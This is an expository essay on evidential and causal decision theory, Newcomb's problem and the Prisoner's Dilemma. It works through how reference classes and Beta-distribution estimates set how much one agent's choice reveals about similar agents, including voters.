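# Reference Classes in Decision Theory: Modelling Choices That Are Evidence About Similar Agents

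## Background: two ways to value a choice, causal graphs and reference classes

Decision theory studies how an agent, anyone or anything that picks between options, ought to choose given what it believes and wants. Most choices matter because of their effects, but some also provide information. A voter who stays at home on a wet election day has reason to expect that people like her are staying at home too, although her choice doesn't cause theirs. The strength of that reason depends on who counts as "people like her". They might be the other voters in her town, her party's supporters, or everyone who hates getting wet, and turnout may differ a good deal between these groups. Each group is a *reference class*, a group of cases whose frequencies someone uses to set a probability for one case.

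An agent in this position has to work out how much her choice reveals about the others. She also has to decide whether this evidence should affect her choice at all if she can't influence them. Philosophers have debated the general form of the first problem since the nineteenth century and the second problem since 1969.

### Two people who reason alike

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) opens with the simplest version, which has only two people. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must either cooperate or defect. They know that they reason the same way and weigh the same considerations, but neither decision has any causal influence on the other. The payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if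 they both cooperate.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | Agent $1,000,000; other $1,000,000 | Agent $0; other $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000; other $0 | Agent $1,000; other $1,000 |

The dollars stand for how much the agent values each outcome. She cares only about her own payoff, and the millionth dollar is worth as much to her as the first.

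If her twin cooperates, the agent gets $1,001,000 by defecting and $1,000,000 by cooperating. If her twin defects, she gets $1,000 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defection pays $1,000 more in either case, so it *dominates* cooperation. But the agent also knows that her twin thinks as she does, so they will almost never choose differently. If she ignores the outcomes in which they do, cooperating gets her $1,000,000 and defecting gets her $1,000, so cooperation is much better.

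*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) presents the dilemma in a way that shows where the payoffs come from. Each prisoner can take a transparent box containing $1,000. A prisoner who leaves the box gets no reward for it, but the partner receives a million dollars. So each prisoner can take a sure thousand, and may also receive a million, depending wholly on what the other does. David Lewis would take the thousand however alike the two prisoners were, because his choice would not affect whether he got the million. He also wrote that Prisoner's Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

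### Newcomb's problem

Lewis's title refers to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in a 1969 essay (Schmidtz and Wright, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, 2008). An agent stands before two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record forecast her choice earlier. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise, and it has now gone away.

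| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the agent's own payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, with "one box" in place of "cooperate" and a forecast in place of the other player's choice. Lewis argued that the match is exact. In Newcomb's problem the agent must be unable to affect the forecast, but the forecast can come before, during or after her choice. No one needs to form a belief about her, as long as the million depends on the result of some process that *could* warrant a prediction. The best such process would be to build a replica of the agent, put it in the same predicament and watch what it does. The easiest replica to find is another human being. The other prisoner is a replica of this kind, so on his view a Prisoner's Dilemma is two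 Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

Versions of the problem differ in how accurate the predictor is. Nozick gave no figure and wrote only of "enormous confidence". Yudkowsky and Soares put the accuracy at 99%. The calculations below use 90%, the figure in a version by the philosopher Arif Ahmed that Neal (2026) mentions in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The puzzle also arises at much lower accuracies.

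A predictor can be highly accurate overall even when a participant's choice is no evidence about what is in the opaque box. Suppose 95 of every hundred participants take both boxes and the predictor always forecasts two-boxing. She is right 95% of the time, but she never fills the opaque box, whatever a participant chooses. Neal therefore requires the predictor to be as accurate for participants who take one box as for those who take both. He also requires that participants have ample time to think *after* the predictor has filled the boxes. Thinking done earlier might influence the forecast, which would give even someone who cared only about causes a reason to lean towards one box.

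### Evidential and causal expected utility

Both standard theories score an act by its expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities have to depend on the act in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of what goes wrong if they don't. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His argument has the same form as the dominance argument for defecting. It fails because studying makes passing more likely. The two theories disagree about what kind of dependence should count.

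*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule that ranks acts by their expected utility conditional on the agent's performing them:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world, S. u(A & S) is the utility of doing A when S holds, and P(S | A) is the probability of S conditional on A, that is, P(S & A) divided by P(A). Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who distinguished the two theories in 1978, described V as an act's news value, meaning how welcome it would be to learn that one had done A.

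*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule that ranks acts by what they would bring about and ignores what they merely indicate. Lewis's formula for it, from 1981, is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A & K)

Each K is a *dependency hypothesis*, a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The probability of K is unconditional, so the agent judges how likely each hypothesis is without regard to which act she will choose, and then considers how A would turn out under each. Two other versions of causal decision theory give the same answer to Newcomb's problem. Robert Stalnaker, in a 1972 letter to Lewis, proposed using the probability that S *would* hold if the agent did A. Brian Skyrms separated the factors that an agent can influence from those she cannot, and averaged over the second group.

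For a follower of EDT facing a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the sums are:

- one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

She takes one box, and by a wide margin.

A follower of CDT considers two dependency hypotheses. Either the opaque box is full whatever she does, or it is empty whatever she does. Let p be her probability that it is full.

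- one box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
- both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

The second line is $1,000 higher for every value of p, so she takes both boxes without needing to know how likely the million is. Her calculation does not use the predictor's accuracy.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the agent thinks the other player is 90% likely to match whichever choice she makes, the amounts are exactly the same. Under EDT, cooperating is worth $900,000 and defecting is worth $101,000. Under CDT, defecting is worth $1,000 more than cooperating.

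One-boxers and two-boxers agree on the payoffs. One-boxers point out that people who reason as they do tend to leave with $1,000,000, while two-boxers tend to leave with $1,000. Two-boxers answer that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrational people, and that a one-boxer who finds her million would have had $1,001,000 if she had also taken the other box. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, one-boxing is auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that it is a sign of a good result but does nothing to produce it. The two sides disagree about whether an agent should ever choose something because it is auspicious. A diagram helps show the difference between auspiciousness and efficacy.

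### Causal graphs, conditioning and intervening

A *causal graph* is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show direct causal influence. The usual kind has no loops, so nobody can follow the arrows from a node back to itself. A standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* uses to show how a regularity can mislead, has three nodes:

barometer reading ← air pressure → storm

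When air pressure falls, a barometer's reading falls and a storm tends to follow soon afterwards. The reading and the storm are correlated because air pressure is their *common cause*. In a causal graph, arrows run from air pressure to each of them, but no arrow runs between them.

To illustrate the graph with invented numbers, suppose the pressure is low on 20% of days. On those days the barometer reads low 95% of the time and a storm follows 70% of the time. On the remaining days the barometer reads low 5% of the time, because it malfunctions, and a storm follows 10% of the time. The table gives the chance of a storm under different assumptions.

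| What one supposes | Chance of a storm |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 22% |
| One looks and sees a low reading | 60% |
| Someone turns the needle to "low" by hand | 22% |
| Pressure is low, and the reading is low | 70% |
| Pressure is low, and the reading is high | 70% |

The second row comes from *conditioning* on the reading. A low reading raises the probability of low pressure from 20% to about 83%, and low pressure makes a storm more probable. This inference goes backwards along the arrow from pressure to the reading, then forwards along the arrow from pressure to the storm.

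The third row comes from an *intervention*, which sets a node's value from outside, removing the arrows into that node and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as "breaking the arrows". If someone holds the needle in place, air pressure no longer affects where it points, so the reading is no longer evidence about the pressure and the chance of a storm goes back to 22%. Changes from an intervention can spread only forwards, to the node's effects, and the barometer reading has no effects in this graph.

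The last two rows show *screening off*, where learning one variable makes a second uninformative about a third. C screens off B from A when P(A | B & C) = P(A | C). Someone who knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer, because the barometer only indicates the pressure.

A follower of EDT treats her own act as an observation, like reading a gauge, while a follower of CDT treats it as an intervention, like turning the gauge's needle by hand. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour described CDT in this way in 1994, and Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* summarizes their view as the claim that causal decision theory "should be understood in terms of interventions".

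The graph also shows why many philosophers distrust EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Skyrms, smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, which develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer $1,000,000. The graph has the same shape as the barometer's, with the lesion in place of air pressure. An agent who conditions on her own smoking finds the lesion more probable, so she gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. This seems foolish because abstaining does not remove the lesion, just as holding up the barometer's needle does not prevent rain.

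Defenders of EDT can reply that a craving the agent has noticed screens off her choice from the lesion. If the lesion works through that craving, then lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about the lesion, and she may as well smoke. Ellery Eells gave a defence of this kind, known as the tickle defence. It is a problem for anyone who favours EDT because it takes one box in Newcomb's problem, since, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, the same defence can yield a version of EDT that takes both. They think the two cases differ in a way that neither conditioning nor ordinary intervention captures, because Newcomb's predictor, unlike a lesion, works from a model of the agent's reasoning.

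### The reference class problem

The 90% in the calculations above was part of the story. Outside such stories, an agent has to estimate the number herself. The obvious way is to look at how often people of some kind have made a given choice, which requires her to decide which kind of people to count.

The difficulty is old and not specific to decisions. Suppose we want to know the chance that a fifty-year-old woman who smokes and works as a roofer will reach 80. In this invented example, 70% of women her age reach 80, compared with 55% of roofers her age and 40% of smokers her age. All three figures could be accurate, and she belongs to all three groups, but we can't get a single probability for her from them.

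Combining the three facts and looking up female roofers who smoke helps only if the records contain enough of them. There may be only eleven, too few to support any percentage. Adding her home town and blood group shrinks the class further, until she is its only member. The frequency is then either 0 or 1, and which one it is won't be known for thirty years.

The English logician John Venn discussed the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He took a probability to be a proportion in a long series of cases, so a single case had no probability until someone placed it in a series. He saw that any person has indefinitely many attributes and so fits into indefinitely many series, and he left the choice among them largely to practical judgement. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science who wrote on probability in the 1930s and 1940s, offered something closer to a rule, which was to use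 the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. On his view, good figures for female smokers override those for women in general.

Reichenbach's rule is sensible, but it does not always produce an answer. "Reliable" is a matter of degree, so two careful people may stop narrowing at different points. There may also be no single narrowest class. Suppose good figures exist for female smokers and for roofers who smoke, but not for female roofers who smoke. The woman then belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the rule gives her no way to choose between them.

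Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this problem extends beyond accounts like Venn's and Reichenbach's, which identify probabilities with frequencies. He found a version of it in each of the main rival accounts, including those on which a probability is a physical tendency, a degree of logical support or a person's degree of belief. Some variants escape it. An account on which any consistent set of beliefs is as good as any other, for example, never has to name a reference class. But Hájek objected that such accounts leave it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide what they believe or do.

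Hájek's positive proposal separates two questions. The first is what the woman's true, unconditional chance of reaching 80 is. He thought this question rested on a mistake, because probability is fundamentally a relation between two things. She has one probability of reaching 80 given that she is a smoker and another given that she is a roofer, and there is no further fact about which is the real one. The second question is which of these probabilities she should use when deciding, say, whether to buy an annuity. He conceded that this question remains. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) builds on his result and makes the same point about degrees of belief. Calling the 40% somebody's degree of belief, instead of a tendency in the woman herself, does not settle which facts should determine the belief.

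Philosophers usually avoid this trouble in Newcomb's problem by stipulation. Neal allows that a participant may know facts about herself, such as that she lives in Paris or hated her decision theory course, but requires that no such fact change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. Without that condition, she would have to ask whether the predictor is as accurate for Parisians as for other people, a reasonable concern if it works by sorting people into categories.

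No such stipulation applies to two strangers in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the agent and the other player are both nurses and chess players. Among pairs of nurses, whether one player cooperates or defects, the other makes the same choice 90% of the time. Among pairs of chess players, the rate is 50%. If the agent follows EDT and thinks of the pair as nurses, she expects $900,000 from cooperating and $101,000 from defecting, so she cooperates. If she thinks of them as chess players, she expects $500,000 from cooperating and $501,000 from defecting, so she defects.

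## Calculating what a choice reveals about similar agents

Among the nurses, the agent's own choice should change what she expects of the other player, because he cooperates with probability 0.9 if she cooperates and 0.1 if she defects. Among the chess players, it should make no difference, because he cooperates with probability 0.5 whatever she does.

The *dependence strength* is the probability that the other player cooperates given that she cooperates, minus the probability that he cooperates given that she defects. It is 0.8 for the nurses and 0 for the chess players. Most real pairs of people probably fall in between. A follower of EDT therefore needs to know how strong the dependence must be for her to cooperate, and how to estimate it when she isn't given the probabilities.

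### The threshold for cooperating

Let x be the probability that the other player cooperates if she does, and y the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Under EDT, her options are worth:

- cooperating: x × $1,000,000
- defecting: y × $1,001,000 + (1 − y) × $1,000 = y × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Cooperating is better when (x − y) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000. Since x − y is the dependence strength, she cooperates when it is above 0.001, so even a very weak dependence can be enough. For example, she should cooperate if she would put his chance of cooperating at 50.2% after cooperating herself and at 50% after defecting.

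Only the difference between x and y matters, so she may cooperate with someone she expects to defect. In Neal's example, the other player cooperates 20% of the time if she cooperates and 10% if she defects. Cooperating is then worth $200,000 and defecting $101,000, although a cooperator has an 80% chance of getting nothing. Neal wonders whether people who favour EDT would give up the $1,000 in a Newcomb problem with these odds. He suspects that more of them would cooperate in the matching Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the numbers are the same.

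Lewis stated the threshold in terms of average reliability. He averaged the agent's probability that the two players will choose alike if she cooperates (x) and her probability that they will choose alike if she defects (1 − y). This average equals (1 + dependence strength) ÷ 2, so a dependence strength of 0.001 corresponds to an average reliability of 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss.

The threshold rises with the extra payoff from defecting. Lewis's general formula for the threshold of average reliability is (1 + r) ÷ 2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. If defecting paid an extra $100,000 instead of $1,000, r would be 0.1, so the dependence strength would have to exceed 0.1 and the average reliability 0.55.

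### Lewis's case that the other prisoner is a predictor

Lewis's argument that a Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem relies heavily on the low threshold. The other prisoner serves as a replica of the agent and takes the predictor's place. A fellow prisoner is usually a poor copy, but that is enough, because EDT and CDT disagree as soon as the average reliability passes 0.5005. Lewis thought that an ordinary partner might well reach that level. He concluded that people who take one box because one-boxers tend to find a million have the same reason to cooperate with a like-minded partner. He called these views "one opinion in two guises", and said the same of his own preference for taking the thousand in both problems.

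Some pairs do not meet even this standard. The prisoners may be too different, they may both be likely to choose at random, or the thousand may be worth too much compared with the million. In such cases EDT and CDT agree that the agent should defect. Lewis was still willing to call this a version of Newcomb's problem, though not a puzzling one. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, was stricter and maintained that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are side-by-side Newcomb problems.

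José Luis Bermúdez rejects the equivalence altogether. He treats the Prisoner's Dilemma as a *strategic* choice, in which each player faces another who is reasoning about the same game. He treats Newcomb's problem as a *parametric* choice, in which the agent takes everything outside her control as fixed. As Neal reports the argument, a player in a strategic game by definition knows nothing about the other player's choice, and this conflicts with the link between choice and prediction that Newcomb's problem requires.

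Neal calls this a dispute about terminology. In his example, Alice and Sue are embezzling from their employer. Neither can authorize a payment to herself, so each has authorized $1 million to the other, and both plan to flee the country. On the morning of the payments, a new policy lets each of them send $1,000 to herself instead. They can't confer, they will never meet again, and each cares only about her own money. Even if Bermúdez is entitled to reserve the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" for games in which neither choice is evidence of the other, Alice still has to decide which payment to make, and she may still think that Sue will probably make the same choice.

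Bermúdez had earlier objected that Lewis's comparison removes the outcomes in which the players choose differently, and that these outcomes make the dilemma puzzling. This objection has some force against perfect twins but much less against the imperfect replicas Lewis had in mind, since players at his threshold choose differently almost half the time. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also defends Lewis against Bermúdez.

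Neal's own reservation is more useful for working out the evidence. Newcomb's predictor makes a separate forecast for each participant, but Sue makes no forecast of Alice in particular. If Sue's choice is a fair guide to Alice's, it is an equally good guide to that of Mary, another embezzler of the same type. Neal therefore compares the Prisoner's Dilemma to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which one prediction covers a whole population. If Alice's choice is evidence about Sue, that is because it is evidence about embezzlers in general.

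### Why similarity is not enough

The relevant fact about embezzlers in general is the proportion who would cooperate. This is the *class rate*, the proportion of a reference class that would choose a given act, and it is unknown by definition.

Suppose Alice knows that 99% of embezzlers in her position cooperate, and that each decides independently. Sue will then cooperate with probability 0.99 whether Alice cooperates or defects. The dependence strength is zero, even though any two embezzlers choose alike about 98% of the time, which makes Sue look like an excellent replica. Alice expects $990,000 from cooperating and $991,000 from defecting, so she should defect even if she follows EDT. Lewis's average gives the right answer, because the two women choose alike 99% of the time if Alice cooperates and 1% of the time if she defects, which averages to 50%.

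Neal points out that this holds whatever the physical causes of the women's decisions. They might have had the same schooling and upbringing. Once Alice knows how often people with that background cooperate, her own decision provides no further evidence.

Now suppose she is unsure of the rate. She thinks that either 90% or 10% of embezzlers cooperate, and that the two rates are equally likely. She is more likely to cooperate if the rate is 90%, so if she does cooperate, her probability for that rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Her probability that Sue cooperates becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she defects, the same reasoning gives 0.18. The dependence strength is 0.64, far above the threshold.

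The general formula, for members who choose independently once the rate is fixed, is

dependence strength = Var(q) ÷ [m × (1 − m)]

Here q is the class rate, m is the probability-weighted average of the rates Alice considers possible, and Var(q) is their variance, which measures how widely they spread around m. If she is certain of the rate, the variance and the dependence are both zero. In the example, the variance is 0.16 and m is 0.5, which gives 0.64 again.

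The formula doesn't cover psychological twins. Alice might know that 70% of people cooperate and still be sure that her twin will make the same choice she does, because the link between them is more specific than belonging to a class with a certain cooperation rate.

The figures for the nurses can't come from a single class with a fixed rate either, since that would make the other player's chance of cooperating the same whatever the agent did. They could arise if nurses play against colleagues from their own hospital and hospitals differ. Suppose 95% of nurses cooperate in half of the hospitals and 5% in the other half, and all the hospitals are the same size. Players then match about 90% of the time, whichever choice one of them makes. Their average winnings are:

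| | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals where 95% cooperate | $950,000 | $951,000 |
| Hospitals where 5% cooperate | $50,000 | $51,000 |
| All hospitals together | $905,000 | $96,000 |

Defectors do $1,000 better in every hospital, yet cooperators do far better overall, because most of them work in hospitals full of cooperators. Neal makes this argument about groups of embezzlers. He thinks the bottom row gives nobody a reason to cooperate, since an agent cannot control which group she belongs to.

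A follower of EDT who doesn't know which kind of hospital she works in will use the bottom row and cooperate. If she found out, she would defect, whichever kind it was. Neal thinks that someone who would defect after learning either answer should also defect before learning it. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has replied to a similar argument about Newcomb's problem. He holds that learning the hidden fact changes the agent's problem, because her act is evidence of that fact only while she doesn't know it. He says that assuming this change makes no practical difference would beg the question against EDT.

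Alice may also learn little about Sue from her own choice because of what she already knows about herself. If she and Sue are similarly tempted by a sure thousand, and Alice has already noticed her own temptation, she has already taken that evidence into account. This is the tickle defence again, applied to a partner instead of a lesion. Ahmed replies that the two women may share a way of deliberating that involves some chance. Alice then can't tell from her desires, or from how she is leaning halfway through, what she will decide. She finds out only by deciding, so her decision still gives her new evidence about Sue.

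### Estimating the dependence from past cases

Alice will rarely think that only two rates are possible. To cover every rate from 0 to 1, she can use a *Beta distribution*, a curve whose shape is set by two numbers, a and b. The probability density at a rate q is proportional to q^(a−1) × (1 − q)^(b−1). The numbers a and b work roughly like tallies of cooperators and defectors. Neal describes Beta(a, a) as about what someone would know after watching 2a embezzlers, half of whom cooperated.

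The average rate under Beta(a, b) is a ÷ (a + b). If Alice regards herself as a typical member of the class, her own choice counts as one more case:

- If she cooperates, her belief becomes Beta(a + 1, b), and her probability that Sue cooperates becomes (a + 1) ÷ (a + b + 1).
- If she defects, her belief becomes Beta(a, b + 1), and the probability becomes a ÷ (a + b + 1).

Subtracting the second probability from the first gives a dependence strength of 1 ÷ (a + b + 1). This is more than 0.001 when a + b is less than 999, so an EDT follower cooperates if what she knows about the class amounts to fewer than 999 past cases. The proportion of cooperators in those cases doesn't matter.

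| Belief about the class rate | Dependence strength | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.333 | $666,667 | $334,333 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.048 | $523,810 | $477,190 |
| Beta(300, 700) | 0.000999 | $300,699 | $300,700 |

Beta(1, 1) treats every rate as equally likely. Someone who knows that little should treat her own choice as strong evidence about the rate, just as one toss of an unfamiliar, possibly loaded coin is good evidence about the next. With Beta(300, 700), the expected payoff from defecting is about a dollar higher than from cooperating. If Alice had seen one fewer cooperator and one fewer defector, the expected payoff from cooperating would be about a dollar higher.

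These results agree with Neal, who considers the case where a and b are equal. He calculates how far Alice's choice moves her estimate from its starting point and gets 1 ÷ (4a + 2), which is half the dependence strength. On his figures, EDT favours cooperating when a is less than 500, meaning that she has seen fewer than about 1,000 cases. The exact limit is 499.5, but this gives the same result when a is a whole number.

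The limit is as high as a thousand cases only because defecting pays so little extra. If it paid an extra $100,000, nine past cases would be enough to make her defect.

The calculation also assumes that Alice is typical. Suppose she thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that her decision is made the way other embezzlers' decisions are, and that otherwise it is unrelated to theirs. Suppose also that she is equally likely to cooperate in either case. The dependence strength is then a tenth as large. She would still cooperate if she started from Beta(1, 1), but about 99 past cases would now be enough to make her defect. Both what counts as a past case and whether Alice is typical depend on the class whose rate she is estimating.

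### Many similar agents: the decision to vote

A dependence strength of 0.0001 is too weak to matter in this game when there is one other player, but it can matter a great deal when there are a million, because the agent's choice is slight evidence about each of them and the effects on her expectations add up.

Voting is the usual example. One vote has almost no chance of deciding a large election, and voting takes time. Concern for other people can explain why someone votes anyway. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan showed in 2007 that although the chance of casting the decisive vote shrinks as the electorate grows, the number of people who benefit from the right result grows in proportion. The two effects cancel, so the expected benefit to everyone can still be worth a trip to the polling station. It is harder to explain why selfish people would vote, and Ahmed suggests that they might be following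 EDT.

Neal considers a referendum that passes only if more than half of all *eligible* voters vote yes, so opponents can stay at home. An unknown fraction q of the electorate will vote yes. A supporter who sees herself as representative will raise her estimate of q if she votes and lower it if she doesn't.

Suppose there are N other eligible voters and her belief about q is Beta(a, b). If she votes, she expects N ÷ (a + b + 1) more of them to vote yes than if she abstains. When N is 1,000,000 and a + b + 1 is 10,000, the difference is 100 votes, compared with the one vote her own ballot adds.

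To see what a hundred votes might be worth, suppose she thinks the result is too close to call, with her belief centred on one half. The referendum is then about 0.8 percentage points more likely to pass conditional on her voting than on her abstaining. Her chance of casting the decisive vote is about a hundredth of that, or one in 12,500. If a win is worth $10,000 to her, voting is worth about $80 under EDT and 80 cents under CDT. If the trip takes time she values at $5, she votes under EDT and stays at home under CDT.

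The figure of 10,000 is invented, and a real voter would have to estimate it, perhaps from how much turnout among people like her has varied. If turnout averages 50% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, the formula for the variance gives a + b + 1 = 625, and her decision to vote is evidence of 1,600 more votes. But she should count only the variation that she can't already explain. If turnout falls mostly when it rains, and she already knows that it is raining, then her own reluctance to go out gives her little new evidence about what the others will do.

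### Do people reason this way?

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people will vote because their vote is a good sign. They gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Participants imagined supporting one of two parties, each with 4 million supporters, in a country with 4 million independents. The details come from Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a graduate student's summary whose archivist doesn't vouch for its accuracy.

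Under one theory, both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates and the independents would decide the result. Under the other, the independents would split evenly and the party with the higher turnout among its supporters would win. A single vote has the same causal effect under both theories, but only the second makes a participant's decision to vote a sign that her party will win, since turnout among people like her decides the election. Participants who read the second theory were more likely to say they would vote.

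The same paper reports an experiment that measured behaviour instead of stated intentions. Thirty-eight undergraduates held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some had been told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others had been told the opposite. Their tolerance changed in the direction they had been told indicated a long life, although changing it could not make them live longer.

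The voting result is weaker evidence about real elections because, as Wikisum objects, people's answers to a hypothetical questionnaire may not match what they would actually do. The participants also may not have been following EDT. According to the same summary, those who read the second theory were more likely to think that their decision would *affect* other supporters. Anyone who believed this was mistaken about causes, and a follower of CDT with the same false belief might vote too.

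*Evidential Equilibria* (2015), a game theory paper, instead proposes that players use their own choices to guess what like-minded people will do, even though they know their choices have no influence on those people. It treats this as a mental shortcut that people use without noticing, not as a valid method of inference. It cites experiments in which people kept reasoning this way when they were mentally busy, and others in which they reasoned this way about human partners but not about non-human ones.

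The Beta calculation suggests that inferring something about others from one's own choice is sound when little else is known, but people seem to keep doing it when they know a lot. *Evidential Equilibria* reports that American voters expect a significant majority of other people to vote for the party they themselves support, even though they can read the polls. If a voter treats a poll of 1,000 people as 1,000 past cases, her own choice should move her estimate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Her own vote therefore can't justify much of the error, though part of it could be explained by her friends, who may mostly share her politics.

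### Neal's objection to counting other people's votes

Neal denies that the inference gives anyone a reason to vote, even when it is sound. The voter's decision doesn't change the other voters' choices, and going to the polls takes time. If we ignore the tiny chance that she casts the deciding vote, abstaining is slightly better for every value of q. Neal concludes that it is also better when she doesn't know q. This is the same disagreement as in the hospital case, and a follower of EDT can make the same reply.

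Neal also gives an example where EDT's advice looks odd even to people who usually like it. A selfish voter is both tolerant and conscientious. Tolerance inclines people towards the liberal candidate, and conscientiousness inclines them towards the conservative. Her tolerance has had more effect, so she supports the liberal. She believes that conscientious people decide whether to vote in a similar way, and that less conscientious people decide more impulsively. Her decision is therefore evidence about how many conscientious people will vote, and most of them support the conservative.

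Suppose her voting is evidence of 100 more votes from conscientious people, 60 for the conservative and 40 for the liberal. Counting her own ballot for the liberal, that leaves the liberal 19 votes worse off. If she follows EDT, she should stay at home to avoid bad news about her own side, even if voting takes no time or effort. If she follows CDT, she would probably abstain too, but only because voting takes time and effort and one vote is unlikely to matter. She would vote if it were easy enough.

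Neal finds the EDT reasoning bizarre. He suspects that EDT seems attractive in ordinary voting cases because its advice happens to match a moral feeling that people ought to vote. But his example assumes that the voter treats her choice as equally good evidence about all conscientious people. She might think she has more in common with conscientious liberals than with conscientious conservatives. If all 100 extra votes came from conscientious liberals, her decision to vote would be evidence that her candidate would get more votes, and a follower of EDT would have a reason to vote.

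## Choosing the reference class

Like Neal's voter, a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can get opposite advice from EDT depending on which group she counts herself in, even if she has good records of how other people have played.

### One pair of players, three classes

Suppose the agent and the other player are both playing this game, are both graduate students, and have both followed the argument for cooperating that the agent is now considering. She has records of 10,000 players in general and 200 graduate students, but none of anyone who had followed the argument. For each class, she starts by treating every class rate as equally likely, then updates on the recorded cases. The Beta formula gives a dependence strength of 1 ÷ (n + 3) after n cases.

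| Class | Cases observed | Dependence strength | Gain from cooperating under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players | 10,000 | 1/10,003 | −$900 |
| Graduate students | 200 | 1/203 | $3,926 |
| People who have followed this argument | 0 | 1/3 | $332,333 |

Cooperating is the better choice only if the dependence strength is above 1/1,000. She therefore defects if she thinks of the pair as players, but cooperates if she thinks of them as graduate students or as people who have followed the argument.

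This is an uncomfortable result, because an agent who would like to cooperate can usually find a class obscure enough to justify it.

Reichenbach's rule, to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, doesn't help much. Two hundred cases give the rate among graduate students to within about seven percentage points. If she considers that estimate reliable, she uses the graduate students and cooperates. If she doesn't, she falls back on all players and defects. *Computing Reference Classes* (2013), which describes an attempt to program rules of this kind, raises a similar difficulty with narrow classes we know little about, as when we know only that a rate lies between 10% and 90%.

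Sometimes an agent doesn't need to choose a reference class. *A Modification to Evidential Probability* (2013) describes a hungry agent with some berries that belong to several classes, which differ in how often their members are edible. She doesn't know whether any of the classes contains another. But if her alternative is starvation, she should eat the berries whichever class she uses. Our agent could also act without choosing a class if all of her classes gave a dependence strength above 1/1,000, but not all of them do.

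### How much classes differ from each other

In the last row of the table, the agent mistakenly treats every rate as equally likely among people who have followed the argument. This ignores 10,000 records of how people play this game, which are surely relevant even though they aren't about exactly the right people.

A layered model, which statisticians call a hierarchical model, uses both. Suppose the 10,000 records show that 50% of all players cooperate, with little room for error. Each narrow class has its own rate, and these rates are scattered around 50%. Some classes might be at 47% and others at 56%. If the scatter follows a Beta distribution with a + b = k, the dependence strength between two members of a narrow class is

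1 ÷ (k + n + 1)

where n is the number of cases observed in that class. A large k means that the classes are much alike. The standard deviation of their rates, a measure of how far a typical class is from 50%, is the square root of 0.25 ÷ (k + 1).

| Standard deviation of class rates | Dependence strength, no cases observed | Dependence strength, 200 cases observed | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
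| 10 points | 0.0400 | 0.0044 | Cooperate |
| 5 points | 0.0100 | 0.0033 | Cooperate |
| 2 points | 0.0016 | 0.0012 | Cooperate |
| 1 point | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | Defect |

The agent should cooperate if the standard deviation is more than about 1.6 percentage points when she has observed no cases, or more than about 1.8 when she has observed 200. The choice between a class with no records and one with 200 therefore matters only if the standard deviation falls between those values. She now has to ask how much classes vary instead of which class is correct, and at least part of that question is empirical.

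In the model, the dependence strength of 1/3 corresponds to a standard deviation of 29 points, which means that she would learn almost nothing about any particular class from knowing the overall rate. That might be true of people who have just followed a persuasive argument for cooperating, but it is hard to believe of graduate students.

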